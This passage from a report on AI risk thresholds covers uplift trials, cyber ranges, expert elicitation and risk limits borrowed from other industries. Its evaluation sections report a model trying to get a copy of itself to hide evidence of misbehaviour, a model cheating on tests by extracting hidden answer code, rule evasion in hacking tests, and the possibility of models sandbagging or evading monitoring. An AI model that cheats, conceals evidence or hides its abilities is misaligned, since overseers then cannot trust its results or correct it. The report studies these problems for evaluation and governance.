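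The result is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift but poor evidence against a doubling. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much uplift is too much, and judging that requires experts to estimate the real-world effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for example, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

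The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. They were all novices, so the trial didn't test how much a model might help someone with related expertise, such as a chemist who lacks the necessary biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

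*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. Novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small, with 10 people on the written tasks and 47 on the programming ones, but even the lower end of its interval is above Hong and colleagues' central estimate.

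The most likely explanation is that the models of 2025 helped more with computer-based work than with hands-on work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. A company that set its threshold using only computer-based tests would therefore probably overestimate how much a novice could do, at least with models of that generation.

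Both studies used models from 2025, so neither shows how much a 2026 model would help someone at a laboratory bench.

### Practice attacks and real incidents

In hacking, evaluators can let a model attempt the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", the 32-step practice network described earlier, and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

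A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to complete an attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence than the gap in scores that the newer version had improved.

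GPT-5.5's results show that one attempt can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its score on The Last Ones as two out of ten, while AISI's post in May gives three. Under the stricter rule described earlier, a model crosses the threshold if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 5%. The lower end is about 3% with two successes and about 7% with three, so GPT-5.5 crosses the threshold only if AISI's figure is used.

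The practice networks are also easier targets than most real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and it plans to build ranges with active defences.

A real incident removes the doubt about realism, but it provides evidence only after the harm has happened. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital's computer systems, nobody could object that the target was artificial. Investigators would still have to judge whether the criminals could have done it without the model, and they wouldn't know how many others had tried and failed.

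Smaller incidents inside a company can give earlier warning. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI, while monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released that summer, found the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this, but added that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A lack of incidents is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or the monitoring may have stopped working.

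### How evidence misleads

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix faults in real software. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks, which rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the test's problems during training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and prior exposure raises it, so evaluators can't correct the score just by adjusting it in one direction. They have to read the failures, and some of the successes, before counting them.

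Models can also get the right answer by breaking the rules. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases this estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

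| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given: far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The right way to score cheating depends on the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. If the worry is that a model could automate AI research, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because a model that steals the answer has done no research. If the worry is hacking, extracting hidden code is close to the ability in question, so scoring it as a failure would hide the danger. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results, because otherwise a developer could pick the score that suits it.

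METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so its conclusion was more an expert judgement than a measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

The Decoder reports that in AISI's hacking tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

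A model is harder to evaluate if it recognises that it is being tested. It might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, though this doesn't prove that it held anything back. Running the test more often wouldn't help, because a model that hides an ability once can hide it every time. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check that models aren't simply learning to evade monitoring.

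More often, the evaluators or users fail to get the best out of the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI access never uploaded a photograph of their work, though those who used the models more did no better in cell culture. AISI allowed each practice attack up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get further.

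Other tests have become too easy. AISI also uses a set of shorter hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each, to compare models over time. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even under that limit. When AISI removes the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. Two models with perfect scores may also differ greatly in ability, and the test can't measure that difference. In biology, companies used to rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on tests. METR observes that they can no longer do so, because models now outperform experts on most of these tests.

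Trials give better evidence than quick tests, but their results often come too late to inform a release decision. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to build a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its test scores, then running another trial if the predicted uplift passes a set limit.

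Both proposals mean releasing some models before a full trial. METR accepts this only if the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards. That excludes models whose weights are public, such as the one described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Why failure proves less than success

Most of these problems make a low score less trustworthy than a high one. Once a model has completed a practice attack by legitimate means, later failures can't show that it lacks the ability. Failures are harder to interpret. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

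Even a perfect test leaves room for doubt. Suppose a model fails 60 attempts in a row. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible, evaluators can look for the rate p at which 60 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A model that never succeeded in testing could still succeed in about 5% of attempts. If criminals used it for 1,000 attacks and each success did $2 million of damage, as in the earlier invented example, that rate would cause $100 million of damage. Evaluators would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring the plausible rate down to 0.1%. They would also have to assume that real attackers won't find a better approach than the evaluators did.

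High scores need checking as well, since a model may have cheated or seen the answers. Evaluators can check a high score by inspecting how the model succeeded. A low score is harder to check because the model might have succeeded in an attempt that nobody made. When evaluators can't rule out a capability, a developer can treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as a precaution.

Better evidence would narrow these doubts, but someone would still have to choose the limit. Levy and Perl propose a certification scheme for AI systems, modelled on aviation, in which a public authority first decides what probability of failure is acceptable. They call this decision "a normative act". Engineers then use statistical tests to check whether the system stays below that probability. These tests measure accidental errors and exclude deliberate attacks, so regulators couldn't apply them directly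 to criminal misuse. The same order would still work for misuse, with officials setting the limit before evaluators measure the model.

Even if a trial put novices' uplift at exactly 1.4, officials would still have to decide whether that was too much. But evidence does affect which limits are practical. A rule against any model that raises novices' success from 5% to 10% would require a trial with about 860 people for each model, which no company could run before every release. Officials who want a limit that strict would have to accept quicker, less direct tests or make the developer prove that the increase is smaller.

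## Using expert judgement and consensus

The twelve biosecurity specialists in the earlier example split seven to five on whether a model's virology advice would help a novice much. A company could use elicitation, asking each specialist for a probability and keeping all twelve answers. These might range from 0.1% to 20%, with reasons for both extremes. The company could instead seek consensus by asking the panel for a statement that everyone accepts. The twelve might agree that the model "could provide meaningful assistance to some users", because each of them can interpret "meaningful" and "some" differently.

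A forecast is more useful when it shows how much experts disagree, because officials can see from a wide spread of estimates how little anyone knows. A rule that twenty companies must follow, however, needs a single wording. Problems arise when a committee negotiates a forecast as if it were a rule, and the most pessimistic members drop their estimates to get a joint report.

### How a structured elicitation works

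Two studies of AI and hacking from SaferAI, a non-profit research group in Paris, show the usual steps in eliciting expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour pilot. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger exercise that followed. Both used the IDEA procedure, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

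In practice, an expert panel consists of whichever invited experts agree to join. The pilot's organisers invited 20 people, and seven answered every question. For the larger study, they approached 43 people, and nine took part. Each of those nine carried 11% of the result, so one more pessimist or optimist could have shifted it noticeably. A developer that bases a threshold on such a panel should report who declined as well as who took part.

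Next, the organisers break up the question. Nobody can say much about the chance that "AI causes a cyber disaster". The pilot instead described a criminal gang attacking a large US company and divided the risk into six parts:

- the number of such gangs
- how often each one tries
- the chance of getting in with a targeted fake email
- the chance of building and installing malicious software
- the chance of then stealing data or money
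- the damage

The experts estimated only the malicious-software step. The organisers told them that a gang without AI succeeds 25% of the time, then described five hacking tasks. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest task and 330 minutes to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI model could solve.

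Smaller questions are easier to answer, but there are more of them. The larger study's scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, had ten factors and five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates per round, giving a range and a written reason for each. The organisers left out any step at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI could add little there.

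Experts need some training before they start, because most of them know their field better than they know probability. A facilitator explains exactly what each number means and sets practice questions with known answers. If the correct answers keep falling outside an expert's ranges, the ranges are too narrow, which is the most common fault. Practice also exposes misreadings in time to correct them. The pilot had only a brief warm-up, and the organisers later discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. In the larger study, one expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

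Each expert then makes a first set of estimates alone, so that nobody copies the most senior person. Under IDEA, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. For the malicious-software step, these might be 20%, 60%, 35%, and 80%. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence seems to reduce overconfidence.

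In the discussion, experts see one another's figures and reasons. It is intended to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test the reasoning, and the facilitator doesn't push for agreement. The pilot's organisers split the experts into two groups because people in groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. They put experts from the same organisation in different groups.

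Each expert then privately revises their estimate, or keeps it if they remain unconvinced. The range usually narrows, but that doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, along with one another's predictions, their estimates of epidemic risk moved closer together. It is unclear from the survey how much they were responding to the trial and how much they were conforming to one another.

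In the pilot, the experts estimated that the AI models of early 2025 would raise the gang's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

### Turning several answers into one

The last step, aggregation, combines the experts' estimates, and the rule used can determine whether a model passes. Suppose officials will tolerate at most a 2% annual chance of some disaster, and five experts estimate it at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

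| Rule | Combined estimate | Within the 2% limit? | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | No | Very high answers |
| Median | 1% | Yes | The middle answer only |
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | Yes | Very low answers |

The geometric mean multiplies the five estimates and takes the fifth root:

(0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × 5 × 20)^(1/5) = 5^(1/5) ≈ 1.4.

The mean is the right rule if each expert's view of the world is equally likely to be correct. The expert who said 20% then adds four percentage points to the mean. The other four experts average 1.65%, so the combined figure stays under 2% only if the first expert's weight falls from one-fifth to less than one-fiftieth. Officials who use another rule should be able to explain why they trust that expert so little.

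There is also a good case for the median, which protects the result from one expert who misread the question. But the median would still be 1% if the most worried expert had said 90%. The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by factors of ten, though it gives a lot of influence to anyone who is very sure that nothing will happen. If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.4% to about 0.35%.

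For a limit on severe harm, the mean is the safer default because it gives weight to the worried minority's estimates. Whichever rule officials prefer, they should commit to it before anyone sees the answers, and they should publish the individual estimates. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report that "the expert estimate is 1%" even if some experts gave much higher figures.

The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 1% success rate, and another expects 1,000 with a 10% success rate. Averaging each factor first gives 550 attacks at 5.5%, or about 30 successes. Multiplying each expert's figures first gives 1 and 100 successes, which average about 50. The larger SaferAI study used the second approach. Each run of its computer simulation picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and used only that person's figures, so a pessimistic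 expert's high estimates for different factors stayed together.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Equal weights give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, devised a method in the 1980s that weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. These values mark out four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth will fall in these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

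The calibration score, C, compares those shares with what happened:

C = probability that χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ).

Here N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the share of true answers that should fall in range i, and sᵢ is the share that did. The sum is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two diverge. The term χ²₃ stands for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how much such counts vary by chance. C is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly.

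An expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also uses an information score, I, which is higher for narrower ranges. The weight is

C × I if C is at least a cut-off α, and 0 otherwise,

divided by the total so that all the weights add up to one.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, answer ten test questions. The true answers fall in Anna's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, so her C is about 0.83. Ben's ranges are too narrow, so his counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, and his C is about 0.002. Even if Ben's information score is twice Anna's, she gets more than 99% of the weight. Narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration, and one or two experts may almost entirely determine the combined result.

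Researchers have long disagreed about whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions beats weighting them equally. Any method will look good on the questions used to set the weights, so a fair test sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the result on the rest. Robert Clemen did this with 14 studies in 2008 and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. In a 2017 paper in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of them, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The later evidence is stronger, though Cooke invented the method. It also shows only that performance on some test questions predicts performance on others, and forecasting an epidemic may be a different kind of problem.

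Good test questions are scarce for AI. The laboratory trial happened to provide one, because the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The virologists' median prediction was that 40% of novices with AI would finish the three central tasks. "Superforecasters", who have strong records in prediction tournaments, predicted 16%. The true figure was 5.2%. The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work and were the least accurate, though there were only 17 of them.

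The institute also compared the whole group with the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, which is a crude version of Cooke's idea. The whole group's median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, and the best predictors' was 0.18%. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters, half of whom gave answers between 0.005% and 1%. Weighting could matter much more with a small panel. In the five-expert example, the mean drops to 1.65% and falls within the limit if the pessimist fails the test questions, but rises to 20% if only the pessimist passes them.

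### What panels have estimated about AI

In the best-known elicitation on AI and biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had passed a particular test by early 2026.

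The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. At the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500. Setting a capability threshold requires a conditional forecast like this because the forecast connects a test score to a harm.

The panel also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if models were also protected against users who trick them into helping and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An AI developer can protect its own models but can't pass the law, so it shouldn't credit its own safeguards with the whole reduction.

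The experts were badly wrong about timing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, most participants didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the study came out.

Passing the test doesn't necessarily mean that o3 had already raised the risk to 1.5%. The experts may have imagined a model far more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. The later survey fits this explanation. Its median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the central tasks, about five times the true figure. The survey also took place after o3 had passed the virology test, but its median risk forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's forecast without the AI advance. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak,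 so the match is only suggestive. Still, experts seem to have underestimated how soon models would pass a written test and overestimated what passing it would mean. A company that bases a threshold on a conditional forecast should ask its experts, once a model reaches the score, whether they still stand by that forecast.

For cyber attacks, some researchers want to feed expert estimates into a Bayesian network, the model of linked probabilities described earlier. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* sketches one for phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords or money. Its variables include how convincing the messages are, how well criminals can target them and how many they send. Experts fill in the probabilities where data are missing, and each estimate counts as if it were a certain number of real observations. In the simplest case,

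updated estimate = (w × expert estimate + successes) ÷ (w + trials),

where w is the number of observations the expert estimate is worth.

One experiment cited in the paper found that 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated AI phishing messages, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. Suppose experts had guessed 30%, analysts had given that guess the weight of 50 observations, and the experiment had covered 100 people. The updated estimate would be (15 + 54) ÷ 150, or 46%. With a weight of 200, it would be 38%. Analysts using such a network therefore have to decide how much weight to give the experts' guess, which determines how quickly evidence corrects it.

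A network like this is hard to check because there is no record of AI disasters to compare it with. The paper suggests asking whether the network would have predicted past incidents. In early 2025, for example, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. If the network rated such a campaign as nearly impossible, it would need new numbers and perhaps new variables.

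The larger SaferAI study filled in networks for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of them, the AI models of October 2025 raised the estimated damage. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, the ransomware attack on a small company. Their answers differed far more on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than on the chance of completing a step.

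For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware case, where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's, so the eight other networks may understate the danger. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and hope critics will use them to find points of disagreement. A developer could use these networks to see that the number of attackers deserves more research, but not to show that its own model is below a 2% limit.

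### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method can be used to collect expert judgements or to reach consensus. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to draw on a group's knowledge without a meeting, where senior or confident people tend to dominate. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually two or three times. Organisers who want consensus also set a rule for when the answers are close enough to count as agreement. IDEA is a modified version of Delphi that includes a live discussion.

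In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each specialist covered only the areas they knew. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy.

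The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were. It put weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, or 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The researchers did not specify those precautions, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly fifteen times the 0.3% that Williams and colleagues' experts gave for an epidemic. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The Delphi category is much wider, since it includes a cyberattack that costs $100 billion, and its figure is a mean, which a few very worried people can pull up, whereas 0.3% is a median. The choice of panel may also matter. Only 20% of the people the researchers could track from invitation to response completed the survey, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for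 such surveys may be more worried than their peers.

The researchers set a strict rule for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. On a five-point scale, more than 60% of the experts had to choose the median answer and at least 90% had to be within one point of it. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The experts broadly agreed that users and the public are the most vulnerable and that developers and governments bear most of the responsibility.

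Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply over how likely the worst outcomes are, and they applied no consensus rule to those answers. The study therefore offers better support for assigning duties than for setting a numerical limit. Saeri and colleagues also say that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as unacceptable. They may well be right, but that is their own judgement, because the survey asked the panel how likely the harms were and did not ask what level would be acceptable.

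In reviews of Delphi experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that the method usually produces more accurate forecasts than an ordinary meeting, and somewhat more accurate forecasts than a simple average of the first answers. Anonymity removes the pressure to defer to a famous colleague, but a chart of everyone's answers can still pull people towards the middle. Organisers can reduce that risk by asking anyone who changes an answer to give a reason, and by reporting the first-round figures alongside the final ones.

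### Committees and the EU Code of Practice

Standards committees negotiate a text until no important group keeps up its opposition. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the member countries then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the draft fails despite a 70% majority. The committee therefore has a strong reason to rewrite the parts those nine members oppose.

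The EU used a looser procedure for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups, commented on successive drafts. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025. The thirteen experts decided what to write, so nobody had a formal veto. But signing was voluntary, and the code would have been of little use if no leading developer signed it. Most large developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

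That chapter sets out much of the procedure. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also define risk tiers, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents.

Each company sets the level of its own tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers that draws on the Code, notes that the Code prescribes neither the definitions of the tiers nor the safeguards that go with them, so METR had to supply its own. Its cyber tier begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking tasks that take a typical human expert eight hours. The model in the earlier example, which completed six of ten practice attacks, would be over that line, since the attack takes a person about 20 hours. If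 another signatory drew its line at 40 hours, the same result would not be enough to cross it.

The Code also leaves much of the method to the company. It calls for "state of the art" modelling of risks but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term, and specialists don't agree on what it means. One developer could run a full elicitation with test questions and published estimates, another could ask a few of its own staff, and both could make some case that they had complied. A regulator can still object to a poor justification, but it has no common numerical standard to hold the company to.

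### What agreement can settle

The Code's pattern, with agreement on procedure but not on limits, is typical.

Consensus can settle definitions. Saeri and colleagues had to decide how many deaths are as bad as the collapse of democratic institutions, and they admit that their scale may not treat such harms consistently. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a scale. That scale would still depend on value judgements, but later studies would use the same ones, so readers could compare the results.

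Developers could also agree on test protocols, including how many attempts to allow, how large a computing budget to give the model, and how to score cheating. The scoring of cheating made a large difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Minimum duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident within a fixed time, are also good candidates. The cost to each company is predictable, and its competitors bear it too.

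Limits are harder to set by consensus. Suppose five companies are negotiating how long a hacking task an AI must be able to complete before safeguards are required, so a longer task means a more lenient rule. The strictest limits they would accept are 4, 8, 8, 16 and 40 hours. Three of them would accept 8 hours, so a majority vote could set the limit there. If all five must agree, the limit can't be lower than 40 hours, and the least cautious company sets it for everyone. This lowest-common-denominator result can occur even when every company acts in good faith.

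Negotiators often avoid that outcome by choosing vague words, which are already common in companies' own frameworks. A company that wants a limit of 4 hours and one that wants 40 can both sign a rule against "significant uplift". They will discover they disagree when a model reaches 20 hours, and by then one of them will have a financial interest in selling it.

Conflicts of interest make both problems worse. Companies know the most about their models and can afford to send people to every meeting, while an independent academic may have to attend unpaid. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained during the drafting of the Code that AI companies got their own workshops with the drafters. A committee needs information from companies, but it could take evidence from them and leave the drafting to people with no stake in the result. It could also publish every objection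 with the objector's name.

None of this helps if a committee's members simply want different limits. The committee can then record the range of limits they favour and leave the choice to officials, or it can vote, as the UN's food-standards body did in 2012 on the livestock drug ractopamine.

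## Comparing AI risk with risks already accepted

When a committee can't agree on a limit, it can look for one that somebody has already accepted. Whether a model passes then depends on what it is compared with. A company could compare its model's risks with those of a nuclear power station, everyday life, its own previous model or a competitor's product. The same model might fail the first comparison and pass the last.

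### Limits from other industries

AI companies have few risk limits of their own to draw on, while older industries have had decades to settle on numerical ones. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and cover narrower systems.

The best-known number is aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies this limit to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so an aircraft's total risk may be higher.

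The number itself began as a comparison. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that roughly 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that system faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

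(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000.

Even if AI developers had a reliable accident rate to start from, they would have no plausible estimate of how many ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

The FAA doesn't rely on numerical probability limits alone, and it doesn't apply them where nobody can estimate the probability. For example, it exempts escape slides and emergency lighting because evacuations vary too much, and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. It also considers mistakes by crews and mechanics infeasible to assign probabilities to. Criminal misuse of an AI model is more like these cases than like a hydraulic pump failure.

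Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two levels for the risk that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a given person living nearby. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

These levels apply to one person's total risk from all the facilities on a site. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler and colleagues of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the same figures "per plant-year". On that reading, a site with ten plants could impose ten times as much risk on its neighbours.

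The British approach grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond nuclear power. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies the resulting limits on individual risk to major chemical hazards, so regulators have already carried a limit from one industry to another.

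Even within one industry, though, there may be several limits. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US regulators want the chance of reactor failure kept below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, while the French limit is 1 in 100,000. An AI company that promised to meet "nuclear standards" could pick the US limit, which is ten times more lenient.

### Risks people already accept

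In a 1969 paper in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using people's behavior to infer what risks they accept. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies through trial and error.

Starr calculated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and estimated their benefits in dollars. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose an activity than when others impose it on them. He also found that the accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit:

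accepted risk ∝ benefit³.

If a technology became twice as beneficial, people would accept about eight times the risk.

An AI company might favor the cube rule, since a tenfold benefit would justify a thousandfold risk. The finding about choice is less favorable to the company, because AI can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as patients whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted attack. By Starr's reasoning, the limit for harm to those patients should be about 1,000 times stricter than for a risk that chatbot users choose to take.

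The weak point of Starr's method is its assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with. They may not know about a danger, as many asbestos workers did not, or may be unable to afford to move away from it. In 1975, the method would also have counted the danger from US federal dams as acceptable. As Behrens and Özcan explain, the US introduced safety rules for those dams only in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

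Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption in 1978 by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought existing risks were too high, and their ratings of those risks had little relation to their ratings of the benefits. They did think more beneficial activities could justify more risk, as Starr had proposed. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result suggests that people's behaviour is poor evidence of the level of risk they would choose.

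### The previous generation

A company can also compare a new product with the one it replaces. France has a rule based on this comparison for metros and trams, *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"), which closely resembles the European transport rule mentioned earlier. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a state guide, explains how to show that a system meets the rule. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) covers automated road vehicles that carry passengers.

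The word "overall" lets designers trade one risk against another. A tram with slightly more door injuries could still pass if it had fewer collisions. Similarly, an AI company could release a model that gives more help with dangerous viruses if it gave less help with hacking, although the two harms would fall on different people. The rule would work better if companies had to apply it to each kind of harm separately.

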